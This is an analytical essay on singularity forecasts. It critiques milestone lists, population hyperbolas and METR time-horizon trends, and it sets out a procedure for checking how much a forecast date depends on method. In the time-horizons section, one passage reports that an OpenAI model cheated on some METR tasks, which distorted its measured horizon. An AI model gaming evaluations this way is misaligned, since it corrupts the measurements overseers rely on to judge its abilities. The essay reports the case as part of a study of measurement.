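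Schmidhuber's own series shows how easy it is to find such events. Each entry is half as far from a date around 2040 as the one before. Writing and the first civilisations come 64 lifetimes before that date, and printing in China comes 16 lifetimes before it. The essay allows an error of about 10% in each date. With lifetimes of 80 years, an event as important as writing could fall anywhere in a window of about a thousand years and still fit the entry at 64 lifetimes.

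Modis's clustering method also causes some of the shrinking in the intervals between milestones. His bins cover longer periods further back, so two events 50 years apart can count as separate milestones in the 20th century but not in the Stone Age. Kurzweil's list is similarly uneven. It includes the personal computer and the World Wide Web as separate events 14 years apart, but treats the Cambrian explosion, which lasted tens of millions of years, as one event.

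The assumption of equal importance is also hard to defend. On Modis's list, the first orangutans count as much as the origin of life. If compilers include less important events as they approach the present, that alone shortens the intervals, and one divided by the interval exaggerates how much change each event brought. The measure also makes the complexity assigned to an event depend on when the next one occurs. A milestone soon after the internet raises the complexity assigned to the internet, even though nothing about the internet has changed.

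Kurzweil replies that the trend does not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen different lists show it. Combining many lists reduces the effect of one author's tastes but can't remove a bias that all the authors share, and everyone who compiled these lists knew the recent past best. Also, two of the fifteen lists are by the same author, Modis.

In 2012 Modis conceded that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain" the pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would know what either was. Modis (2025) partly answers this concern in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that people should remember the most important events, and that the forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for people to have forgotten anything comparable.

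That is a reasonable defence of the last five centuries, but it means discarding most of the evidence. A forecast that depends on six dates gains little support from the billions of years before them. The defence also does not show that people judge recent events by the same standard as older ones.

Records kept as events happen would avoid much of this bias. American patents are one such record, and Bellina and colleagues find that their number has grown roughly exponentially since about 1860, with no singularity. But patents are a poor substitute for milestones, since most are minor and the law has changed over time. Population and economic output, which do not depend on anyone's choice of events, show that growth did speed up after 1700, so the bias cannot explain all acceleration. The objection from memory mainly undermines the claim that a single curve describes the acceleration of life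 and technology over billions of years.

### AI as a milestone

In his 2022 paper, Modis used recent history to choose between his curves. The exponential had predicted five milestones by 2021, but he wrote that none had appeared in the 25 years since the internet. He saw many small advances, but nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

This claim no longer holds. By December 2026 more than a billion people were using AI, and AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Modis dates a milestone from when society begins to feel its effects. He dated the internet to 1995, when less than 1% of the world's population was online, so it would be hard to justify leaving AI off the list. In his 2025 paper he counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and dates it to 2023, ten years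 earlier than he had predicted the next milestone from his logistic curve.

Modis fitted the logistic again to a new list that covers only human history. The list has 128 events, which form 14 milestones. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the events, and Modis checked and edited them. The control of fire is now dated to 700,000 years ago, compared with 325,000 on the old list. The new fit puts the next milestone after AI in 2052 and the ones after that in 2092 and 2163. Using only events that appear at least twice changes the first date to 2050.

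The new fit still forecasts a slowdown, but the evidence for it is weaker. AI came 28 years after the internet, the shortest interval on the list, so the milestones have not yet begun to spread out. The midpoint, which was at the internet in the old fit, is now about three quarters of the way from the internet to AI. The estimated midpoint also moved with the forecast date in Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic.

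If AI counts as one milestone, there are still fewer milestones than the accelerating curves predict. The exponential predicted five by 2021, and Korotayev's formula implies four by late 2026. Modis's method would combine all recent AI advances into one milestone, as it did with the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, DNA and Sputnik. Counting advances in language, mathematics, programming and biology separately could give four, but would be inconsistent with that method.

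The date chosen for AI matters as much. If AI began in 2012, when deep learning had its first big successes in image recognition, it arrived almost exactly when Korotayev's curve predicts a milestone. If it began in 2023, the gap since the previous milestone is 28 years, which is between the 17 years his curve implies and the 38 years of Modis's original logistic, and slightly closer to the logistic.

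Modis expects no further milestone of this rank until about 2050, while Korotayev's formula, taken literally, predicts several more before 2029. These predictions would fairly test the two curves only if forecasters agreed beforehand on what counts as a new milestone and what counts as part of AI. Otherwise a new medical technology that AI systems helped to develop could support either curve, depending on whether the compiler lists it separately from AI.

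## Fitting recent measures of AI progress

A list of milestones contains only one or a few entries for AI. Tests of AI systems have supplied dozens of data points since 2019, and forecasters have fitted hyperbolas, exponentials and S-curves to them. The series are short, so the choice of what to measure affects the forecast as much as the choice of curve.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

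Most AI benchmarks are tests with a maximum score of 100%, so a benchmark score has to level off whatever happens to the ability behind it. The research group Epoch AI uses a standard model of test scores that shows why. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds an index of mathematical ability by assuming that an AI system with ability θ answers a given question correctly with probability

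1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the question and a measures how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. If θ rises by the same amount every year, this probability follows an exact logistic curve over time, with its midpoint on the date when ability equals difficulty. The S-curve comes from the test, and its ceiling is no evidence of a limit to AI.

A change of scale can also create a singularity. If a score rises in a straight line by c a year and reaches 100% at time t*, the odds of a correct answer (successes divided by failures) at time t are 1/(c(t* − t)) − 1. This is a hyperbola that goes to infinity at t*.

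Time horizons, composite indices such as θ, and the amount of AI output a dollar buys have no built-in ceiling, but their units are still a problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, so the data can't establish whether ability is growing exponentially. Indices that report θ and e^θ rank all systems identically, but if θ rises linearly, e^θ rises exponentially. It is safer to forecast when a system will pass a threshold than to forecast a growth rate, because the date is the same on either scale.

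### Counting AI systems and papers

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* uses counts of AI systems and papers rather than measures of ability. Its main series is the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, and a second series counts AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023.

The study fits the first series with three stacked logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research. The first two have midpoints in 1957 and 1993 and ceilings of 15 and 63 systems. The third, for deep learning, has a midpoint in mid-2024 and a ceiling of 1,665 systems. A single logistic curve fitted to the papers has its midpoint in late 2024. The study concludes that the current wave was moving fastest around 2024, will fade around 2035 to 2040 without a new theoretical breakthrough, and will not lead to a singularity soon.

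The later dates, 2040 for the systems and 2036 for the papers, come from the study's convention that a wave ends two standard deviations after its midpoint, when a logistic curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. On the fitted curve, the number of new systems per year peaks at about 96 in 2024 and falls to about 10 by 2040.

Both midpoints fall within two years of the last data point, which is where S-curve fits to unfinished growth tend to put them. The study's separate fits by type of developer also contradict its headline result. They put the midpoint of the latest wave in 2017 for universities, 2022 for companies and 2021 for collaborations between the two. If those dates are right, growth in all three was slowing by 2023, so their total could not have been growing fastest in 2024. The three fits add up to almost exactly the same number of systems in 2023 as the fit to the total, but their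 ceilings add up to about 1,250, compared with about 1,740 for the fit to the total.

The stacked S-curves fit the past better than an exponential or a single logistic curve, which is unsurprising given how many parameters they have. The closest rival was a log-periodic power law, the kind of curve with a critical date that Johansen and Sornette fitted to population. The study compares the curves by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. The S-curves did much better on university systems alone. But on the total number of systems, the series behind the 2024 midpoint, they scored 168.6 and the power law 168.9, so this criterion hardly distinguishes a wave that fades from a trend heading for a critical date.

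Later measures of AI ability are evidence against the forecast. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures sped up with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. These are AI systems trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. A count of systems could still have peaked in 2024 if developers now release fewer and stronger ones, but then the count is a poor guide to the singularity the study set out to assess. The forecast is also hard to refute because it makes an exception for breakthroughs, and a defender could call reasoning models a fourth wave.

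### Five hyperbolas and one date

Cam Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, half-seriously fitted hyperbolas to five series. They were scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test), the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of arXiv papers on "emergent" behaviour in the previous twelve months. The equation for each series was

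x = k/(t* − t) + c

with a separate k and c for each series and one t* for all of them.

The first attempt failed because the total error kept shrinking as t* moved further into the future, so the best date was always the last one the search allowed. When t* is very distant, the part of the hyperbola that covers the data is almost straight, and k and c can give it any slope and height. If a series rises in a noisy straight line, the best fit will therefore always be at the most distant date available.

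Cam Pedersen then looked for series that fitted best at some finite date and worse on either side of it. Only the count of "emergent" papers did, and it gave a singularity date in 2034. Without that series, the date returned to the edge of the search range. A reader later found three wrong MMLU scores, but correcting them did not change the date because the MMLU scores had never influenced it.

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The claim about excitement fairly describes a series that counts papers using a fashionable word, but the claim about machines doesn't follow. MMLU scores were already near 90% and had little room to rise. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line there means exponential growth. The Copilot series had only two data points, which a hyperbola of this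 form can fit perfectly. Pedersen got the date by choosing the one series out of five short ones that had a peak, and a noisy series can have a peak by chance.

### Time horizons

The most widely used measure without a ceiling comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. They then fitted a logistic curve to each system's success rate against task length, measured by the time people took. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon. It measures task difficulty, not the system's working time, since AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

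From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year:

| Systems released since | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

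The figures for 2019 agree partly because METR reused the old measurements for systems released before 2023. The revision shortened the later doubling times by lowering the horizons of old systems and raising those of new ones. GPT-4's horizon fell by more than a third, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the faster growth comes from a change in the test.

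METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for using an exponential curve. For systems released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A logistic curve is a poor choice because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason still holds, but most of the apparent acceleration came after the period covered by the first.

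In April 2026, Epoch AI backtested eight curves on newer data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For METR's series, it used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth and a hyperbola means growth faster than hyperbolic. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier systems. Across the three measures that sped up, the line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI could not determine the form of growth.

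This is the same dispute as the one between Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's single accelerating process, but over a few years instead of ten thousand. It matters for the same reason, because some of the smooth curves have a singularity and two straight lines do not. The two lines have an advantage in this comparison because they were fitted with knowledge of where to divide the systems. A forecaster at the start of 2024 would have had only the first line and would have badly underestimated progress over the next two years.

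Some of the acceleration may come from the way METR converts success into hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability is therefore enough to raise a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. The leading systems moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which could do 40-minute tasks according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

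Fast growth continued beyond the easy stretch, so that stretch can't explain all of it. In METR's revised figures, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes that November. The horizon therefore doubled about every 113 days, compared with 196 days over the long run. But this estimate depends on two systems with wide margins of error, and the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes.

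Uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks affects the estimated time horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor raises or lowers the whole line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date when the trend reaches any threshold by about five months.

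The measurements became much less certain during 2026 because too few of the tasks were long enough to test the leading systems. Understanding AI gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a horizon of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and suggests that its apparent leap may be noise. In May METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures reliable.

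METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They also warn, in the paper's full title, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

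### Adding up shrinking doubling times

If doubling times are shrinking, the question is whether they add up to a finite total. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. The doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. For a first doubling time T and a ratio r below 1, the sum of this series is

T + Tr + Tr² + … = T/(1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 4 months (T = 4) and each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (r = 0.9), infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. With r at 0.95, they fit into 80 months. With r at exactly 1, every doubling takes 4 months, so growth is exponential and the total time is infinite.

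This is the general growth equation in another form. A ratio of r corresponds to the ε for which 2^(−ε) = r. The simple hyperbola has an ε of 1, so its ratio is 50%. A ratio of 90% corresponds to an ε of 0.15, and 95% to 0.07.

| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Growth after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10-fold | 415-fold | 3.8 million-fold | 40 months |
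| 95% | 9-fold | 124-fold | 3,200-fold | 80 months |
| 100% | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold | never |
| 105% | 7-fold | 42-fold | 196-fold | never |

After a year, the first and third rows differ by about 30%, far less than the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster with a year of data therefore can't tell a curve with a singularity in 40 months from a curve without one.

Whether actual doubling times imply a singularity depends on how they are interpreted. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon doubled a little over twice between the middle of 2024 and the middle of 2025. If the doubling time shrank evenly over that period, each doubling took about 87% as long as the one before, and at that rate the horizon becomes infinite around 2028. If it shrank all at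 once, when reasoning models arrived, each doubling since then has taken as long as the one before, and the horizon never becomes infinite. Epoch AI's pair of lines slightly favours the second interpretation.

An infinite horizon is possible, unlike an infinite population. METR defines the horizon as the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, so a system that succeeds more than half the time at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Such a system could still fail often and have limited abilities. Predicting when the horizon will become infinite therefore means forecasting reliability on long tasks, not an intelligence explosion.

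### Is progress still speeding up?

The strongest evidence for a recent acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's systems were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

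The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the increase on this index at 1.9-fold, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' systems. The 1.4 figure could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier systems, or that Anthropic's systems are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

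Earlier in 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed less dramatic explanations for a jump in Anthropic's results. The company might have caught up after lagging behind, or trained an unusually large system, which would bring gains forward without speeding up progress for long. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

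A growth curve gives a date for a singularity only if the pace of progress keeps increasing. An ability index that rises twice as steeply as before still rises in a straight line. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the pace might keep increasing. Progress comes from computing power and better software, and if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speedup. For AI to make software improve two to three times as fast, labour would therefore have to speed up roughly four to nine times.

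Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and notes that Anthropic staff report a speed-up of about twelve. The same reasoning implies that help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, and has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate further. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts for fully automated AI research to 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate.

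Figures from inside other companies suggest more caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. For the best systems on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon at an 80% success rate was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted.

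The size of that gap matters less than the slower growth. If real work lagged 133-fold behind the benchmark but improved at the same rate, it would reach any given level seven doublings later, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. METR has found similar exponential trends in fields with very different time horizons. If real work improves more slowly, the gap widens and a date extrapolated from the benchmark has little practical meaning. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether it does, but they bear more directly on the economy than benchmark scores do.

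METR's assessment and Naam's comparison can both be accurate, since they cover different companies, and METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks while Naam's figures describe everyday work. METR's and Epoch AI's results support the view that progress has accelerated since 2024 on tasks that a computer can check. It is much less clear whether the pace is still rising across the industry, and it would have to keep rising for a singularity date to follow.

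### Data that would separate the curves

The most direct test would be a longer series of time horizons. In the table above, a ratio of 90% gives more than six times as much growth after two years as a ratio of 100%, a difference large enough to detect even with poor measurements. But if the horizon starts at 16 hours, the steady exponential reaches about 1,000 hours by then, or half a year of full-time work. The accelerating curve reaches more than three years of work. METR would have to find people to spend that long on a single task. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

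A more practical test is to measure successive doublings on an unchanged set of tasks. The doubling times in METR's table can't be used for this because the period since 2019 includes the other two periods. Separate periods would show whether the doubling time fell once and then held steady, as two straight lines imply, or shortened each time. If progress follows an S-curve, doubling times should lengthen on several measures that have no built-in upper limit. A single benchmark flattening near 100% would not count as evidence of an S-curve.

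Forecasters would also need to know how fast computing power grew over the same periods. If progress accelerated while computing power grew at its usual rate, and accelerated most at the companies that rely most on AI for research, a feedback loop would be the most likely explanation. Anthropic could help by publishing its index scores for every system, along with each system's release date, and measuring success on work that needs judgment as well as on tasks with a checkable answer.

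## Testing how far a date moves when the method changes

A published singularity date usually rests on one data series, one curve and one way of fitting it. Its margin of error, if it has one, assumes that all three are right. Refitting the data with other reasonable choices shows how much the date depends on the forecaster's choices rather than on the historical record. For example, Johansen and Sornette's date moved from 2034 to 2062 when the population data ended in 1999 instead of 1970.

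### An audit procedure

Start by reproducing the published date from the published data. Then change one thing at a time and write down the new date:

1. End the data ten, twenty and fifty years earlier. If the date keeps moving later as data are added, growth has probably stopped accelerating.
2. Try other curves, including at least one that never reaches infinity, such as an exponential or a logistic.
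3. Let the exponent vary if the forecaster fixed it.
4. Fit the logarithms if the forecaster fitted the raw figures, or the raw figures if the forecaster fitted the logarithms.
5. Change the error model, which is the assumption about how far, and in what pattern, the data stray from the curve.
6. Leave out each data point in turn, and each series if there are several.
7. Fix the date at many different values, refit everything else each time, and plot the misfit against the date.

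The choice in step 4 determines how much each data point influences the fit. Fitting the curve to raw population figures gives an error of 50 million people the same weight in the year 1000 as in 1950. Fitting it to logarithms instead gives a 10% error the same weight in both years, so the medieval estimates have far more influence.

Most fits assume that errors are independent, so an estimate above the curve in one century doesn't make the next more likely to be above it. Roodman's model instead lets a shock change all later growth. If errors persist in this way, the data contain less independent evidence than they seem to, and the usual margin of error is too narrow.

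The plot in step 7 is the most informative part of the audit. A deep, narrow valley means that the data determine the date well, while a shallow one means that many dates fit almost equally well. Johansen and Sornette had this problem with direct fits of their power law, which they called "highly degenerate". Even in their more elaborate fits to the Dow Jones index, the typical error was only 0.3% larger for a singularity in 2067 than for one in 2053. If the misfit keeps falling to the edge of the plot, the series contains no date, which was true of four of the five series in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*.

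### Two population curves 73 years apart

Korotayev uses a rounded version of the 1960 population curve, 215,000/(2027 − t), which gives population in millions. He reports an R² of 0.996 for the years 1000 to 1970. In *The World Population Singularity*, Allen Downey found 300,000/(2100 − t) by trial and error, using data up to 1950. The table compares both curves with the lowest and highest historical estimates that the U.S. Census Bureau collected.

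| Year | 215,000/(2027 − t) | 300,000/(2100 − t) | Historical estimates (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 209 | 273 | 254–345 |
| 1800 | 947 | 1,000 | 813–1,125 |
| 1900 | 1,693 | 1,500 | 1,550–1,762 |
| 1950 | 2,792 | 2,000 | 2,400–2,558 |

Both curves follow the broad record, and neither falls more than 18% outside the range of estimates. The curve ending in 2027 is too low for the year 1000 and too high for 1950. Downey's curve is slightly low for 1900 and clearly low for 1950, and he notes that the latest points are higher and rise more steeply than the model. He also found a poor fit before 4000 BCE, but the estimates for that period are so rough that this hardly counts against the curve.

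The 1950 figure fits the earlier date better, but only if the exponent stays near 1. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the 1960 equation and suggests that a date of 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

A fuller test uses the eight UN estimates in the Census Bureau's table for 1000, 1250, 1500, 1750, 1800, 1850, 1900 and 1950. The baseline below is a simple hyperbola fitted to the logarithms of these estimates. Each other row changes one thing. The last two columns are a backtest, since none of the fits used data from after 1950.

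| Fit | Singularity date | Forecast for 1974 (billions) | Forecast for 1999 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2083 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Raw figures instead of logarithms | 2051 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Without the estimate for 1950 | 2113 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Without the estimate for 1000 | 2072 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Free exponent (best value 0.72) | 2005 | 3.9 | 13 |
| Actual population | | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The date moves by more than a century, although every row uses the same kind of equation and nearly the same data. Letting the exponent vary has the largest effect, moving the date 78 years earlier. Changing the weighting moves it by 32 years, and leaving out 1950 moves it 30 years later. Leaving out any one of the other seven estimates moves it by at most 11 years.

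The baseline curve's misfit is 8.7% at its best date, 9.3% at 2100 and 12% at 2050. With eight points and two fitted numbers, the standard 95% range includes every date at which the total squared error is less than about twice its minimum. That range, about 2046 to 2133, excludes the 2005 date from a curve with a typical misfit of only 3.4%. A margin of error calculated within one model can therefore exclude the date given by a better-fitting model.

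The errors of the baseline curve also come in runs. The UN estimates are above the curve in 1000 and 1250, below it from 1500 to 1850, and above it again in 1950. Independent errors would rarely follow this pattern, so even the range of 2046 to 2133 is too narrow.

A forecaster who trusts modern population estimates far more than medieval ones might rely almost entirely on those for 1900 and 1950. A simple hyperbola through the UN figures for those years reaches infinity in 2045. Historians' estimates differ by only about 13% for 1900 and by less for 1950, but if the true figures could lie anywhere within the Census Bureau's ranges, the date could be anywhere from 2027 to 2088.

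The backtest doesn't settle which fit to believe. The curve with the free exponent fit the data up to 1950 most closely, and its forecast for 1974 was within 3% of the true population. But its forecast for 1999 was more than double the true figure, the worst in the table. Its singularity date also passed without a singularity, despite the close fit and the accurate forecast 24 years ahead.

A long record can make such a forecast look like a short extrapolation. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, said that they had to extend their evidence only 4% beyond the last observation, and so could predict the date to within about ten years. Johansen and Sornette likewise noted that the 80 years between the peak in population growth and their singularity date are only 4% of the period they studied. But on a hyperbola, the population rises from three billion to infinity within that last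 4%, so the length of the record in years is a poor guide to how far the forecaster is extrapolating.

### Moving the milestone date from 2029 to 2045

Korotayev's fit to Modis's milestones, 2.054/(2029 − t), can be tested the same way. In the next table, the numerator stays at 2.054 and the singularity moves to 2045, the year Kurzweil gives. The observed rates come from the version of the list that Korotayev used, in which the gaps after 1775, 1900 and 1950 are 125, 50 and 45 years.

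| Milestone | Observed milestones per century | Predicted, date of 2029 | Predicted, date of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1775 | 0.80 (gap of 125 years) | 0.81 (124 years) | 0.76 (131 years) |
| 1900 | 2.00 (50 years) | 1.59 (63 years) | 1.42 (71 years) |
| 1950 | 2.22 (45 years) | 2.60 (38 years) | 2.16 (46 years) |

The 2029 date does better for 1775 and 1900, and the 2045 date does better for 1950, but neither is close for 1900. This evidence gives little reason to prefer 2029 to 2045.

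Older milestones can't settle which date fits better. The list covers ten billion years, but only the last few centuries contain any useful information about when the curve ends. Moving that date by 16 years changes the predicted rate by 17% for 1950, 3% for the Renaissance, 0.3% for the invention of writing, and less than one part in 100,000 for the first stone tools, 2.2 million years ago.

Modis similarly found that his own fits would barely change if he dropped the first two milestones, and would not change much if he dropped everything before humans. He offered this to reassure critics who objected to putting the Big Bang and the internet on one list. But the early events are harmless only because they have so little influence on the forecast.

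### Why a high R² says little about the date

Korotayev calculated the R² of 0.999 for the milestone curve on logarithmic axes. R² equals one minus the squared misfit divided by the squared spread of the data around their average. A typical gap between milestones differs from the logarithmic average by a factor of about 300, while the curve typically misses by a factor of 1.2. Because the spread is so large, even a curve that was wrong by a factor of two at every milestone would have an R² of 0.985.

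The next table shows the R² for four singularity dates, with the 2.054 unchanged. The last column gives the R² calculated from the rates instead of their logarithms.

| Singularity date | R² on logarithmic axes | R² on ordinary axes |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.9984 | 0.58 |
| 2029 | 0.9988 | 0.96 |
| 2045 | 0.9988 | 0.96 |
| 2100 | 0.9981 | 0.80 |

On logarithmic axes, moving the singularity date by a century hardly affects the fit. The high R² is good evidence that the gaps between the listed milestones shrank by a roughly constant factor, but that would be equally true if the singularity were in 2000 or 2100. On ordinary axes, the fit gets worse for the earliest and latest dates, but it cannot distinguish 2029 from 2045 and depends almost entirely on the last three gaps.

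Korotayev finds a correlation of 0.997 between world population and the milestone rate on Panov's list, and takes it as support for a single process behind both. But both quantities rise steeply at the end, so a few recent points can produce a correlation that high on a linear scale, regardless of how the two were related earlier.

Logarithmic axes can also hide the choice of date. On the time axis of Kurzweil's milestone graph, each step to the right cuts the time before the present to a tenth, so the axis approaches the present but never reaches it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum asked why this graph didn't put the Singularity "right on our doorstep" instead of 40 years away. Kurzweil replied by email that extending such a plot isn't valid, and that a valid graph needs an ordinary time axis.

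Kevin Kelly goes further in The Technium, an online book in progress, arguing that any graph with two logarithmic axes will show a singularity at time zero, which is now. He is right about graphs that count time back from the present, because choosing the zero point also sets the singularity date. Korotayev avoids this problem by estimating the zero point from the data, but the table shows that the data constrain the estimate only weakly.

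### Published dates compared

These papers also cite two dates from other work. Korotayev mentions a 2001 analysis of evolutionary turning points by Sergey Grinchenko, which gave 1981. In a late note, Johansen and Sornette cite a study by Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou of economic crises in Western civilisation from the Neolithic to 1975. The gaps between crises shrank by a factor of about 1.32 each time, which led to a date of 2080 ± 30. Johansen and Sornette found the agreement with their own date of 2052 ± 10 striking, but the two ranges overlap only between 2050 and 2062.

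| Source | Published | Series | Curve | Date | Meaning of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | Population | Hyperbola | 2026 | Infinity |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2001 | Population | Power law | 2078 | Infinity |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2001 | Population | Power law with oscillation | 2056 | Infinity |
| Roodman | 2020 | Population | Hyperbola with shocks | 2175 | Infinity (median) |
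| Yakovenko | 2025 | Population since 1700 | Hyperbola | 2030 | Infinity |
| *The World Population Singularity* | undated | Population to 1950 | Hyperbola | 2100 | Infinity |
| Hanson | 1998 | Economic output | Hyperbola | 2004 | Infinity |
| Roodman | 2020 | Economic output | Hyperbola with shocks | 2047 | Infinity (median) |
| Johansen and Sornette | 2001 | Dow Jones index | Power law with oscillation | 2053 | End of accelerating growth |
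| Nottale and colleagues | 2000 | Economic crises | Shrinking gaps | 2080 | Gaps reach zero |
| Grinchenko | 2001 | Milestones | Shrinking gaps | 1981 | Gaps reach zero |
| Panov | 2005 | Panov's milestones | Shrinking gaps | 2004 | Gaps reach zero |
| Korotayev | undated | Panov's milestones | Hyperbola | 2027 | Infinite milestone rate |
| Korotayev | undated | Modis's milestones | Hyperbola | 2029 | Infinite milestone rate |
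| Modis | 2022 | Modis's milestones | Logistic | 1990 | Midpoint |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Computing power | Exponential | 2045 | Threshold |
| *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* | 2025 | Number of AI systems | Stacked logistics | 2024 | Midpoint |
| *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* | 2026 | Papers on "emergent" AI behaviour | Hyperbola | 2034 | Infinity |

Comparing rows that differ in only one respect shows why their dates differ. Roodman applied one model to output and to population and got dates 128 years apart, so that gap comes from the data. Panov and Korotayev analysed the same list of events but got 2004 and 2027, so that gap comes from the method. The 22-year gap between Johansen and Sornette's two population fits also comes from the method, since the fits differ only in that one adds an oscillation.

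Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same data and curve. Korotayev reads 2029 as a rough sign that acceleration is ending. The Big History scholar Akop Nazaretyan, whom he criticises, uses the same kind of curve to date the start of a new stage of history, a more profound change than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Kurzweil's *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) uses "singularity" to mean something like the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinity. Refitting the curve cannot decide between these readings, because they concern what will happen rather than when the curve ends.

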